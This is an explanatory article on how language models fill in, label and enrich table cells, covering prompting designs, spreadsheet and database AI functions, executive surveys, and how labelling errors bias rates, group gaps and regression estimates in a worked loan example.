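# Language models that fill in, label and enrich tables: how their errors reach decisions

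## How language models fill in, label and enrich tables

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. Most people know these models as chatbots, but analysts also use them to fill empty table cells, such as an answer that a survey respondent skipped, the category of a written complaint or a company's industry. The completed table then goes into a *downstream analysis*, which may be an average, a regression, a predictive model, a ranking or a decision about one person.

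### Three tasks in one table

These invented loan records need three different kinds of work.

| Applicant | Age | Education | Income | Loan officer's note | Reason for arrears | Employer | Employer's industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | College | 52,000 | Missed two card payments while in hospital | | Northgate Haulage | |
| B | 36 | College | | Lost job in March, working again since June | | Ellery & Sons | |
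| C | 58 | Secondary | 38,000 | Says a transfer went astray, no paperwork | | Port Street Clinic | |
| D | 41 | Secondary | 33,000 | Fewer hours since the plant changed owner | | Castor Group | |

Applicant B's income is missing from a column that is otherwise filled in. Replacing the missing value with an estimate is called *imputation*. The estimate can draw on the rest of B's row, on the other rows (which show what people of B's age and education earn) and on what the model learned about incomes in training. How much each source contributes varies a good deal from case to case. *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of data preparation with language models, gives the example of inferring a missing city from a telephone area code, which relies almost entirely on general knowledge.

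The "reason for arrears" column requires *labelling*, which means assigning each record a category or score, usually based on text attached to it. Many papers use the term "annotation" instead. Here the evidence is in the note, and other rows are useful mainly as examples of how to apply the categories. Labelling is difficult because careful readers can disagree. One might file Applicant C's note under "bank error" and another under "unexplained".

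*Enrichment* adds a new attribute to existing records from a model's knowledge, a document or the web. The name Northgate Haulage strongly suggests the firm's industry, but for Ellery & Sons, a model without a document or a web search must either recall the firm from training or guess. Zhou and colleagues use "enrichment" for a wider group of tasks that includes labelling. The distinction between enrichment and imputation also depends partly on how the table is set up, since the same lookup would count as imputation if the industry column already existed with one gap in it. The term *filled-in value* covers any cell that a model produced, by any method.

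The three tasks differ in what a checker could compare the result with. B's income has a true value, which B knows but the lender does not. A firm's industry is usually on public record. A label can often be checked only against a *reference label*, the value that the best available procedure would assign. That procedure is typically careful reading by experts.

### From row to prompt to cell

A language model takes in text, so a script first writes the table's rows out as text, in a format that varies between studies. In *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) replace column codes such as AGE with plain headings, put each attribute on its own line, and end with the question whose answer is missing. In *LLM-Forest*, He, Ban and colleagues (2024) join pairs of the form "feature: value;" and end with a list of the missing features.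 In *A Context-Aware Approach for Enhancing Data Imputation with Pre-trained Language Models*, Hayat and Hasan (2024) write whole sentences, so that a number in a table of wines becomes "The alcohol content in the wine is 12.47".

Users also have to decide how much of the table to put in each prompt. Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation*, tried seven sizes, from 20 rows by 5 columns to 100 by 10, and chose a window of 40 rows by 10 columns that slides across the table. They split each dataset into five parts for testing. One part of the small Iris dataset of flower measurements, about 30 rows, fits in a single window, while one part of the larger of their two criminal reoffending tables took 93 windows. Cells outside the window cannot influence the value being filled in, and in a table with more than ten columns, those cells include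 part of the same row.

The prompt then sets the task and the allowed outputs. Holtdirk and colleagues' prompt gives the survey's region and dates, lists the permitted answers and rules out any other text. Mangussi and colleagues began with a bare description of the task and got unstable results: some models described a nearest-neighbour calculation instead of returning numbers, or wrote long explanations. So they added rules against code, explanations and placeholders such as "?". The rule against placeholders removes the obvious way for a model to leave a cell empty, so a row with almost no useful information gets a value that looks as definite as any other.

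The temperature setting controls how much a model's replies to the same prompt can vary by chance. Mangussi and colleagues set it to 0.1 to get nearly the same value each time, while Holtdirk and colleagues set it to 1.0 because they want the variation. In their preferred format, the model returns a probability for every permitted answer, and the script draws one answer at random according to those probabilities. If the reply gives "very important" a probability of 0.6, the script picks that answer in about six draws out of ten. Repeated draws produce several completed tables, which multiple imputation uses to account for uncertainty about the missing values.

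Next, the script parses the reply. Many pipelines ask for JSON, a text format with named fields that programs can read, and some use "structured output" features that confine the model to valid labels. Mangussi and colleagues check for the wrong number of columns, leftover gaps and broken formatting. If a reply fails, their script tries again, up to three attempts with growing pauses. If all attempts fail, it inserts column averages. On their synthetic tables, the script never used this fallback for Gemini 3.0 Flash or Claude 4.5 Sonnet. It used the fallback in 1.85% of cases for Devstral 2 and 14.94% for GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, so a fair share of the output attributed to GPT-4.1 Nano consists of column averages.

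Checks of this kind test only the form of an answer. When He and colleagues prompted GPT-4o without any example rows, it left more than 9% of the missing cells unfilled in each of two datasets, and its replies for a person's age included "18000". A format check can find the unfilled cells, but catching the 18,000 takes a rule about plausible ages, and no rule will catch an age that is plausible but wrong.

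Finally, the script writes the value into the table without marking the cell as filled in. Zhou and colleagues formally define imputation as a function that takes a dataset with gaps and returns one without. Research code records the gaps in a *mask*, a second table of ones and zeros with the same shape as the first, because experimenters need it to score their results. An analyst who saves only the completed table loses that record, and readers of the table can't tell an estimated income of 52,000 from a reported one.

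### Why the cell is empty

How well a missing value can be estimated depends on why it is missing. The statistician Donald Rubin introduced the standard classification of these reasons in 1976. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (Fan, 2026) expresses it in terms of the full table $X$, its observed part $X_{obs}$ and the mask $M$.

If a faulty scanner occasionally blanks an income, whoever the applicant is, the values are *missing completely at random* (MCAR), or $P(M \mid X) = P(M)$. The lender has fewer incomes to work with, but the rest are a fair sample, so the loss reduces precision without introducing bias.

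Now suppose that younger applicants skip the income question more often, but that among applicants of the same age, those who skip it earn neither more nor less than those who answer. This is called *missing at random* (MAR). The name is confusing because the gaps follow a pattern, but the pattern depends only on values the table records: $P(M \mid X) = P(M \mid X_{obs})$. A method that takes age into account can therefore estimate the missing incomes from the complete rows. Fan's example is a survey in which men withhold their weight more often than women do, regardless of what they weigh.

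Finally, suppose applicants with low incomes leave the cell blank because they fear a refusal. Whether an income is missing now depends on the income itself, so the values are *missing not at random* (MNAR). The incomes that remain are too high at every age, so a method that learns from them fills in values that are too high. MNAR also covers gaps that depend on facts outside the table, for instance if applicants paid in cash skip the question and no column records how applicants are paid.

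The table cannot show whether MAR or MNAR holds, because that would require the missing incomes. In principle, a language model looks most attractive here, because in training it may have learned information about low earners that the surviving rows lack. But Holtdirk and colleagues point out that this outside knowledge can no more be checked against the data than the MAR assumption it replaces.

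Experimenters start from a complete table and delete values, so that they know the right answers. Studies that use the same label for their missing data can delete different values. For MNAR, Hayat and Hasan delete values in the bottom 30% of a column, while Mangussi and colleagues make high values more likely to disappear. Holtdirk and colleagues delete half of the answers and run the experiment both ways, once with low values more likely to disappear and once with high values. One published result "under MNAR" may therefore be about missing low values and another about missing high values.

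### The older imputers

Experiments compare language models with a few established methods. The simplest is *mean imputation*, which fills every gap with the column's average, or with its most common value if the column holds categories. Applicant B would get (52,000 + 38,000 + 33,000) / 3 = 41,000, and so would every other applicant with a missing income. The method ignores the rest of the row and makes incomes look more alike than they are.

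*Nearest-neighbour imputation* finds the *k* rows most similar to the incomplete one and averages their values. With *k* = 1, applicant B gets 52,000 from applicant A, who is close in age and has the same education. With *k* = 3, the method uses every other row in this small table and gives the column average of 41,000. Mangussi and colleagues use *k* = 5 and first rescale every column to run from 0 to 1, so that a column with values in the tens of thousands doesn't outweigh a column of ages. Comparing every row with every other becomes slow as the table grows. In a test by He and colleagues, the search took about 10,000 seconds for 5,000 records.

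*Multiple imputation by chained equations* (MICE) fits a model, typically a regression, to predict each incomplete column from the other columns. It fills the columns one at a time and repeats the cycle, because each newly filled column changes the predictors for the rest. When only one column has gaps, a single pass is enough. Holtdirk and colleagues use a variant with *predictive mean matching*. If the regression predicts an income of 47,000 for applicant B, the method finds the five applicants with complete records whose predicted incomes are closest to 47,000 and copies the actual income of one of them. Every filled-in value is therefore one that a real applicant reported, which rules out impossible values such as negative incomes.

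*missForest* keeps the column-by-column cycle but replaces the regression with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. It first fills the gaps with averages, then improves those estimates. Trees can capture relations that a straight line misses, such as an income that rises until age fifty and then falls. Mangussi and colleagues used 10 trees per forest, while Hayat and Hasan used 100, so Mangussi and colleagues may have compared language models with a weaker version of the method.

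*TabPFN*, a newer method, is a "foundation model" for tables. Prior Labs trained this neural network in advance to predict one column of a table from the others, so users don't have to build a model from scratch for each dataset. To fill in missing answers, Holtdirk and colleagues give it the rows where the answer is present, obtain a probability for each possible answer in the remaining rows, and draw an answer at random according to those probabilities. Mangussi and colleagues ran it with default settings.

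### Designs built on language models

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare imputation methods in *On LLM-Enhanced Mixed-Type Data Imputation with High-Order Message Passing*, and none of the older ones handles free text. They rate existing language-model imputers, by contrast, as strong on text and weak on numbers. In *Empowering Tabular Data Preparation with Language Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) group the designs by whether the language model works alone or as one component among several.

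The simplest design is direct prompting, in which the prompt contains instructions and the incomplete row, or a window of rows, and the model replies with the missing value. Early versions sent a separate question for each missing cell, which is slow and expensive for a large table. Labelling and enrichment commonly use direct prompting too, with a note or a company name in place of the incomplete row. Some systems, such as RetClean and LakeFill (both in the survey by Zhou and colleagues), first retrieve related material from outside the table and add it to the prompt. Others fine-tune the model by training it further on table tasks, which requires training data and computing time before the model can fill any cells.

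Prompting with similar complete rows changes the model's input without changing the model. Holtdirk and colleagues turn each respondent's row into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and pick the 10 or 100 complete respondents closest to the incomplete one. The prompt shows these respondents with their answers, followed by the person whose answer is missing. They tested 84 configurations, varying, among other things, whether the examples were the most similar respondents, the least similar, a random set or a deliberately diverse one. They chose the most similar respondents, together with stated probabilities. This is nearest-neighbour imputation with a language model replacing the averaging step. To measure what the model contributes, they also ran the same retrieval without it, taking the most common answer among the neighbours.

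He and colleagues built LLM-Forest around GPT-4o in 2024, when the main worry was that a single reply might be unreliable. It asks the model to fill in an incomplete row three times, with different neighbouring rows each time, and takes a vote. To find these neighbours, it links every row to its values, merges values shared by largely the same rows, and takes short random walks from the incomplete row to one of its values and on to another row with that value. Each link has a weight of $\log(1 + p)$, where $p$ is the value's estimated probability. He and colleagues call this weight self-information, but it grows as a value gets more common, whereas self-information as usually defined, $-\log p$, shrinks. Two patients who share a common trait therefore count as more alike than two who share a rare one, which seems the wrong way round for finding informative neighbours.

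Each of the three prompts also asks for a confidence level. A "high" vote counts 1.0, a "medium" vote 0.6 and a "low" vote 0.3, so two medium votes (1.2) beat one high vote, but two low votes (0.6) do not. The analogy with a random forest is limited because all three votes come from the same model and differ only in the example rows it received. Voting therefore doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes regardless of the examples.

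CRILM, Hayat and Hasan's design from the same year, replaces missing values with descriptions of what is missing instead of estimates. ChatGPT-3.5 writes a short description for each column that has gaps, such as "Malic acid quantity missing for this wine sample", and a script inserts it wherever a value in that column is missing. A smaller language model then trains on the resulting text to predict an outcome, in this case the class of wine. An advantage of this approach is that the gaps stay visible. However, it serves prediction only, because sentences can't be averaged as numbers can, and by the definition above it is not really imputation. For this reason, He et al. left an earlier method by Hayat and Hasan out of their comparison.

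UnIMP, which Wang and colleagues published in 2025, combines a language model with a second neural network, on the premise that a prompt with a handful of rows loses the pattern of the whole table. It represents the table as a *hypergraph*, a network whose links can each join any number of points. Every cell is a point, one link joins all the cells of a row, and another joins all the cells of a column. The second network passes information back and forth along these links until the representation of B's empty income cell reflects both B's other attributes and the whole income column. A further module merges this representation with the language model's own processing of the row, and the language model's output stage produces the value. Training adjusts the added parts and the output stage, while the rest of the language model stays frozen. It uses tables cut into equal chunks and hides more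 and more cells as it goes on. UnIMP therefore requires a training run and access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial model generally do not have, whereas the prompting designs only require sending the model text.

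## Where the practice is used, according to product documents and surveys

Spreadsheet and database companies now sell direct prompting as a built-in function, so it no longer requires a script. A user selects a column, writes an instruction in ordinary language and gets a new column back.

### A formula in a spreadsheet

In Google Sheets, the function is `=AI()`. Suppose the lender's table is in a sheet, with the loan officer's notes in column E. To label applicant A's note, an analyst could type this into cell F2:

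`=AI("Classify the reason for arrears as illness, job loss, bank error or unexplained.", E2)`

The analyst then copies the formula down the column, selects the cells and clicks "Generate and Insert". For each row, the model receives the instruction and that row's note, and its reply appears in the cell. One click can fill up to 350 cells. Enrichment works the same way. Google's example is a formula that uses Google Search to find the birthday of a book's author.

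This formula is less suited to imputation because the function can't read the whole sheet. The other applicants' incomes don't affect the estimate for applicant B unless the analyst includes them in the formula's range.

Fill with Gemini, which Google (2026) introduced in April, is closer to imputation. When a user drags down from a completed cell, the feature fills the other cells in the column based on the context of the table. It needs only one completed cell, whereas Enhanced Smart Fill, another feature in Sheets, needs at least three example rows and does not run on numeric or date columns. By July, Google (2026) was offering Fill with Gemini in several business plans and in its paid consumer plans.

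Google advertises Fill with Gemini as nine times faster than manual entry, based on a study of 95 participants doing a 100-cell task. In the announcement, Google doesn't state how many cells were correct or whether the time included checking them.

When a user inserts output from the AI function in Sheets, the version history records the edit as the user's. The cell's formula still shows that the AI function produced the value, unless someone replaces the formula with plain text.

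### A query in a database

Larger tables usually sit in a data warehouse, a database built for analysis, which analysts query in a language called SQL. Google's warehouse is BigQuery, and its main competitors include Snowflake and Databricks. All three have a labelling function with nearly the same name. In BigQuery, following the pattern in Google Cloud's *The AI.CLASSIFY function*, the lender could write:

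```sql
SELECT applicant, note,
  AI.CLASSIFY(note, ['Illness', 'Job loss', 'Bank error']) AS arrears_reason
FROM loans;
```

The result is a table with a new column, `arrears_reason`. The query would look the same for four loans or four million. An analyst can immediately count loans by reason, as if a loan officer had recorded the reason on each file.

The label a note receives depends on the list of categories. Applicant D's hours were cut, which is not illness, job loss or a bank error. In their standard single-label mode, the Snowflake and Databricks functions return the one label that fits best, so a note like D's would probably be labelled "Job loss". An analyst who wants the model to return "none of these" when no label fits has to add that category.

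The three products differ in how much information they provide about each answer. The table draws on Google Cloud's *Generative AI overview*, Snowflake's *AI_CLASSIFY* and Databricks' *ai_classify function*.

| | BigQuery | Snowflake | Databricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output for each row | A bare value | An object containing the label | A bare label in version 1; an object with the label and any error message in later versions |
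| If a row fails | Empty cell (NULL); by default the query succeeds even if every row fails | Empty cell; the query carries on | Empty cell if the function cannot classify the text |
| Confidence score | None | None | Optional in version 2.1, off by default |
| Who chooses the model | Google | Snowflake | Databricks, which may replace it |

An empty cell is at least visible, and BigQuery adds a warning when some rows fail. If BigQuery runs out of quota partway through a job, the gaps are probably close to missing completely at random (MCAR). But if the function fails on very long notes, the gaps will be concentrated in complicated cases, and a count of the remaining labels will under-represent those cases.

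A wrong label gives no such signal. BigQuery has more general functions that return the model's full response and status, but its simpler "managed" functions, including AI.CLASSIFY, omit them. Results can also change when the vendor replaces the model. If Databricks did so between March and April, the share of complaints labelled "billing error" might change even though customers were complaining about the same things.

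Labelling is harder when the list of categories is long. Snowflake accepts more than twenty categories but warns that accuracy might drop. Databricks allows up to 500, and for longer lists it recommends first retrieving the most likely labels for each document and having the model choose from those. If the retrieval step misses the right label, the model can't choose it. This is a serious limitation for official classifications of occupations and industries, which have hundreds of codes. National statistical offices assign such codes to written survey answers, but none of these product documents reports an office using the functions to do so.

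Salesforce offers a similar function, which it recommends for short texts such as support cases, and Alibaba Cloud has one that accepts up to 20 fixed labels. Access is often broad. Snowflake lets every user in a customer's account call its AI functions unless an administrator withdraws the permission.

### What Snowflake's customers run

Documentation describes what a vendor expects customers to do. Evidence of what they actually do is rarer, but *Cortex AISQL*, a 2025 paper by Liskowski, Chen and colleagues at Snowflake, analyses customers' queries from July to September 2025. The researchers wanted to make the queries cheaper and faster, so they measured cost and running time.

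Most of the statements were SELECT queries like the one above, which return a result without necessarily saving it. A label may therefore be discarded once a total is computed, leaving no column to inspect. Nearly 40% of the queries involved more than one table, and these took over 58% of the running time. Liskowski and colleagues conclude that "semantic joins" are common, meaning joins in which the model matches rows by meaning, for example by deciding which product a customer is complaining about in a sales call. The 40% figure is weaker evidence for this than they suggest, because a query can also link two tables by an ordinary customer number and use the model for something else.

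The ways these products cut costs also affect the values. Snowflake can answer yes-or-no questions about each row with a *cascade*, in which a small, cheap model handles most rows and passes those with low-confidence answers to a larger model. On benchmark datasets, this ran two to six times faster and kept 90–95% of the larger model's quality. One column can therefore contain answers from two models, and the larger model never checks the mistakes that the small model makes with high confidence. Liskowski and colleagues don't report how often the values in customers' tables were wrong.

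### Excel's COPILOT function

In August 2025, Microsoft released a preview of `=COPILOT()`, an Excel function that let users run a language model from a spreadsheet formula, but later abandoned it. The preview was for subscribers who had signed up to test early versions of Excel. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, and each user could run it 100 times every ten minutes. Microsoft recommended it for summarising text, generating text and sample data, and "classifying or tagging content".

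Microsoft also listed uses to avoid: numerical calculations, questions that need information from outside the selected cells, lookups within the workbook, recent data, and anything with legal, regulatory or compliance implications, including financial reporting. Bastick (2025) relayed the list to readers of the accountancy body ICAEW in *Introducing Excel's New COPILOT Function*.

Under numerical calculations in this list, Microsoft told users to rely on ordinary Excel formulas for "any task requiring accuracy or reproducibility". This is advice about arithmetic, and the same page recommends the function for classification. Press reports applied the phrase to the whole function, and Bastick joked that it covered every task. The broader reading has some basis, because Microsoft also described the function as best suited to situations where "deterministic accuracy is not required" and warned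 that results could change on recalculation. Both points apply equally to labels and calculations.

The advice was also hard to follow, because the same column can serve several purposes. A bank could have used the function to sort complaints, which was within the recommended uses, and then reported the number in each category to a regulator, which Microsoft advised against.

Bastick's own tests show why arithmetic was on the list. He gave the function initial sales and growth rates for five products and asked for a five-year table. The table looked right, but every figure in the final year was wrong. One cell showed 22,517 instead of 22,497, an error of less than 0.1% that few people would notice by eye. The function also correctly listed the 27 countries of the European Union, but wrongly included two territories in its list of Australian states.

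Microsoft withdrew Excel's COPILOT() function on 14 September 2026. The function had never reached ordinary subscribers, and according to Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()*, Microsoft gave no technical reason for withdrawing it. Office Watch's guesses at the reason are cost, legal risk and security.

In workbooks still in use after the withdrawal, results already calculated stay in their cells, according to Microsoft's *COPILOT Function*, but a cell that recalculates now shows the error #NAME?. Before the deadline, Office Watch advised users to convert the formulas to plain values. Doing so keeps the results but removes the formulas, which may have been the only sign that a model had produced them.

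Microsoft now directs users to the Copilot pane, a chat beside the sheet where they describe what they want. One suggested request is to classify the sentiment of 99 cells and put the results in a new column. The pane has an editing mode that changes the workbook directly, so Office Watch is wrong to object that someone has to paste in chat answers by hand. Office Watch also points out that a formula stays in the workbook. Without one, the results are harder to check later, because a formula shows the prompt and the cells it used.

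The pane can write ordinary Excel formulas, so Excel can do the arithmetic that the old function got wrong. This doesn't help with labelling, where no formula gives the right answer. Microsoft still advises against using the pane for decisions in sensitive areas such as finance, law and medicine, and tells users to verify anything it creates before relying on it.

### What surveys measure

KPMG (2026) surveyed 1,013 senior leaders in 20 countries in March and found that active use of AI in finance departments had more than doubled in two years. Dayanand, in *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?*, reports a Harris Poll for the software company Dataiku in which 86% of 800 senior executives relied on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, in daily workflows. Neither figure shows how many companies let models fill in tables, because a company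 that uses AI only to draft emails could count towards either.

Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences*, published in August 2026, describes a survey on AI use and errors. It covered 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals (847 of them top executives) and 367 institutional investors. Of the executives, 84% were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output without human review, and 26% said internal audits had found AI errors that reached external audiences or board members. Workiva sells software for producing and checking corporate reports, so it benefits if companies worry about unchecked AI.

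The release doesn't give the wording of the questions, but according to FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*, the confidence question was about AI outputs in annual reports. Fewer practitioners than executives were confident (76% compared with 84%). Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* splits the executives' figure into 45% who were very confident and 39% who were only somewhat confident.

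The two findings can both be true, since it is reasonable to be somewhat confident in a system that has made a mistake. If both percentages refer to the same group of executives, at least 10% must have given both answers, because 84 and 26 add up to 110. The overlap could be much larger, but the published figures don't show its size.

The 26% is a share of executives, or about 220 people if all 847 answered, not a share of companies, reports or AI outputs. An executive whose company produced one bad sentence in a board paper counts the same as one whose company published a table full of wrong figures. Companies that don't audit their AI use can't find errors this way, so they would lower the percentage even if their output were worse. Lagonsin (2026) reversed the finding in the trade report *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds*, writing that audits had caught the errors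 before they reached outsiders.

Accounting Today reports the Workiva figures alongside three other surveys that show a similar pattern and whose sponsors also have something to sell. The most relevant is a December 2025 survey by Parseur, which makes software for extracting data from documents. In it, 88% of US business leaders were very or somewhat confident in the data feeding their analytics and AI systems, while 69% reported finding errors in data taken from documents at least sometimes. The survey is relevant because data taken from documents often ends up in a table, but people also type in such data by hand, and the question doesn't separate their mistakes from a model's.

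The answer "at least sometimes" also doesn't indicate how many cells are wrong. A company that finds one bad cell in a million and a company that finds one in twenty could both give it. To measure an error rate, someone has to check a sample of filled-in cells against the correct values. None of these surveys included such a check, and the product documents don't report one for customers' tables. Published research and public records allow a closer look, through a review of 93 research papers and three United States government cases.

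## How an error in a column changes an estimate or a decision

A company that checks a sample of its filled-in cells learns its error rate, but not how far its results are off. The same error rate can barely change the results of one analysis and make those of another badly wrong, depending on which records the model gets wrong and how the analyst uses the column.

### A rate and a decision

Suppose the lender has 10,000 loan files and wants to know which applicants made a false statement. An expert who read every file would find false statements in 500 of them, or 5%. The lender has a language model label the files instead. The model's *sensitivity*, the share of those 500 files that it flags, is 90%. Its *specificity*, the share of the other 9,500 that it leaves unflagged, is 95%.

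| | False statement | No false statement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 475 | 925 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,025 | 9,075 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The model labels 9,475 files correctly, an accuracy of 94.75%, which is slightly below the 95% that a model would score if it never flagged anyone. The lender's estimate of the false-statement rate is 9.25%, nearly double the true rate of 5%. There are 19 honest applicants for every dishonest one, so even a low error rate among the honest produces many wrong flags, and the 50 missed cases offset few of them.

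The consequences for individual applicants are worse. Only 450 of the 925 flagged applicants made a false statement, so a lender that refuses everyone the model flags would wrongly refuse 475 people, more than half of those flagged. Raising the specificity to 99% would cut the wrong flags to 95 and bring the estimated rate down to 5.45%, while catching the 50 missed cases would not help the applicants wrongly refused.

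### A gap between two groups

Analysts are often more interested in a difference than in a rate, and it is tempting to hope that errors cancel out in the comparison. They do so only in part. Suppose a second group of applicants, from another branch, has a true rate of 15%, and the model's error rates are the same for both groups. For a group with true rate $p$, the measured rate is

$$p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p) \times (1-\text{specificity}).$$

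This gives 17.75% for the second group, so the measured gap is 8.5 percentage points, while the true gap is 10. The measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.85 here. Statisticians call this shrinkage towards zero *attenuation*. It is a fairly benign error, since the measured gap is still in the right direction and, apart from sampling error, is no larger than the true gap.

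That reassurance no longer holds under *differential error*, where the error rate differs with another variable in the analysis, such as the branch. For example, the second branch's loan officers might use abbreviations that the model often misreads. In the next table, the first branch's measured rate stays at 9.25% while the model's performance on the second branch varies.

| Model's performance on the second group | Second group's measured rate | Measured gap (true gap: 10 points) |
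|---|---|---|
| Same as on the first | 17.75% | 8.5 points |
| Sensitivity falls to 60% | 13.25% | 4 points |
| Specificity falls to 85% | 26.25% | 17 points |

If sensitivity in the second group fell below one third, the measured gap would reverse. Error rates that differ between groups can also create a gap where none exists. If both branches had a true rate of 5% but specificity was 95% in one and 90% in the other, the measured rates would be 9.25% and 14%.

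Differential error occurs in practice. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023) tested whether the errors language models made in labelling interviews were related to the interviewees' characteristics. In many cases they were, and more often than with the conventional supervised models it compared them with. The language models of 2023 are well behind today's, and a statistically detectable relation can be small, so the finding is better evidence that the problem exists than of its present size.

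### When the filled-in column is the outcome

A regression extends this comparison to several predictors at once. Write $Y$ for the reference label, $\hat{Y}$ for the model's label and $e = \hat{Y} - Y$ for the error. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, give the condition under which an analyst can use $\hat{Y}$ as the outcome in place of $Y$ and still get unbiased linear regression estimates:

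$$E[e \mid X] = 0.$$

The errors must average zero among records with any given combination of the predictors $X$. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025), a framework for using model output in economics, shows that when this condition fails, the estimated coefficient equals the true one plus the coefficient from a regression of the errors on the predictors.

The loan example follows this formula. With equal error rates, the average error is +4.25 points in the first group (9.25 − 5) and +2.75 in the second (17.75 − 15). The difference is −1.5 points, so the estimated gap is 8.5 points instead of 10. When sensitivity in the second group falls to 60%, the average error there is −1.75 points, the difference is −6, and the estimated gap is 4 points. If the average error were the same in both groups, it would make both rates wrong without changing the gap between them.

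A wrong yes-or-no label lowers a group's measured share of yeses if the true answer is yes and raises it if the true answer is no. A group with more true yeses therefore gets more of the errors that lower its share, so groups with the same error rates can have different average errors. With a numeric column such as income, a model's errors can average zero in every group, and a regression with income as the outcome then becomes less precise but stays unbiased.

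Even if a column's errors average zero across the whole table, estimated differences between groups can be wrong. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on language models as stand-ins for research participants, includes a short derivation of this. Suppose a model's figures for charitable donations are one dollar too high for supporters of one party and one dollar too low for supporters of another, and the two groups are the same size. The overall average is right, but the estimated difference between the parties is off by two dollars.

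Yang and Wang ran a simulation to show that an AI annotator's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how its errors change an estimate. In the simulation, a researcher uses labels that the annotator assigns to patients' notes to study whether a new antibiotic causes more adverse reactions than an older drug. They generated 10,000 patients, half of them on the new drug, and set the true effect to 1.0 on the log-odds scale of logistic regression, which means that the new drug multiplies the odds of a reaction by about 2.7.

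The first simulated annotator flipped 15% of all labels at random, so it was 85% accurate. With its labels, the regression gave an effect of 0.62, which is ordinary attenuation. The second was 93.6% accurate, but it missed 25% of reactions among patients on the new drug and only 1% among those on the older drug. With its labels, the estimate was 0.37, which made the new drug look much safer than it was. The third was 93.8% accurate and missed 3% of reactions on the new drug and 30% on the older one, which raised the estimate to 1.43. The researcher would report that the new drug multiplies the odds of a reaction by about 1.4 using the second annotator's labels, or by about 4.2 using the third's.

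Yang and Wang chose these error rates to illustrate the problem, and the gap between missing 25% of cases in one group and 1% in the other is large. Their simulation shows what can happen but doesn't measure how often it happens. They also reran two published studies with labels from different models, and the estimates again changed considerably.

### When the filled-in column is a predictor

Now suppose the lender uses the flags to explain how much money it loses on each loan. Loans with a false statement lose 10,000 more than other loans. The regression compares flagged loans with unflagged ones, but 475 of the 925 flagged applicants are honest, so flagged loans lose on average only 4,865 more than loans to honest applicants. Unflagged loans lose on average 55 more, because they include the 50 missed cases. The measured difference is therefore 4,810, or 48% of the true one, whereas the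 same column preserved 85% of the gap when it was used as the outcome.

Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, writes this factor as one minus the share of flagged records that are wrong, minus the share of unflagged records that are missed cases. Here the factor is 1 − 475/925 − 50/9,075 = 0.48. Both shares depend on how common the true cases are. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a true rate of 15%, the factor would be 0.74. A model whose labels work well as a predictor in one table can therefore do badly in another where the category is rarer, even if its sensitivity and specificity are the same.

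Random error in a numerical predictor has a similar effect. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) simulated a regression of students' performance on how specific their study goals were, with a true slope of 0.50. The estimated slope was 0.49 with clean scores and 0.29 when the scores contained random error. Adding one point to every score left the estimate at 0.49, but it raised some scores to 3 on a scale with a maximum of 2, which would mislead anyone reading the scores themselves.

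These calculations assume that the labeling errors are unrelated to the outcome. Farahat tested a case where they were related. He used a seven-billion-parameter language model, small by current standards, to label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, then estimated how much more the remote jobs paid. Using the model's labels, he estimated a gap of 0.086 log points, or about 9%. When he used a checked sample to correct for the errors, the estimate rose to 0.14, or about 15%.

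The model rarely labeled a non-remote job as remote, so someone who reviewed only the postings it labeled remote would have judged the labels excellent. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and the missed jobs paid about 8% more than comparable remote jobs that it caught. It tended to catch short postings that announced remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once, and long postings tend to be for better-paid jobs. The misses therefore moved well-paid jobs from the remote group to the comparison group. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, about two-thirds of the bias disappeared.

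When a predictor has several categories, mislabelling mixes the groups' coefficients. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, studied race as auditors infer it from people's names and addresses, with a statistical formula rather than a language model. They show that the coefficient for each inferred group is a weighted mixture of the true groups' coefficients, which pulls estimated disparities towards the majority group. In their data on car insurance premiums in North Carolina, however, the errors also varied with the neighbourhood's racial make-up and wealth, and such errors can make a disparity look larger or smaller than it is. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, note more generally that error related to the variables under study can bias a coefficient in any direction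 and even reverse its sign.

Adding records to a table does not remove the bias that errors in a column cause. Ten times as many records cut an estimate's *standard error*, which measures how much it would vary from sample to sample, by about two-thirds, but the bias stays the same, so the analyst becomes more confident in a wrong number. *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) shows that treating such variables as ordinary data gives biased estimates and invalid confidence intervals. A method's *coverage* is how often its 95% confidence intervals contain the true value, and it should be about 95%. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), labels that were 90% accurate produced a coverage of 40%. When Farahat drew 200 new samples from his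 postings, none of the uncorrected intervals contained the true coefficient.

### Why a bound on the error is not enough

*Plug-in use* means analysing filled-in values as if they were observed, without correction. Ludwig and colleagues examine whether it would be justified if a model's vendor could promise that every label is within some small margin, $\delta$, of the reference label.

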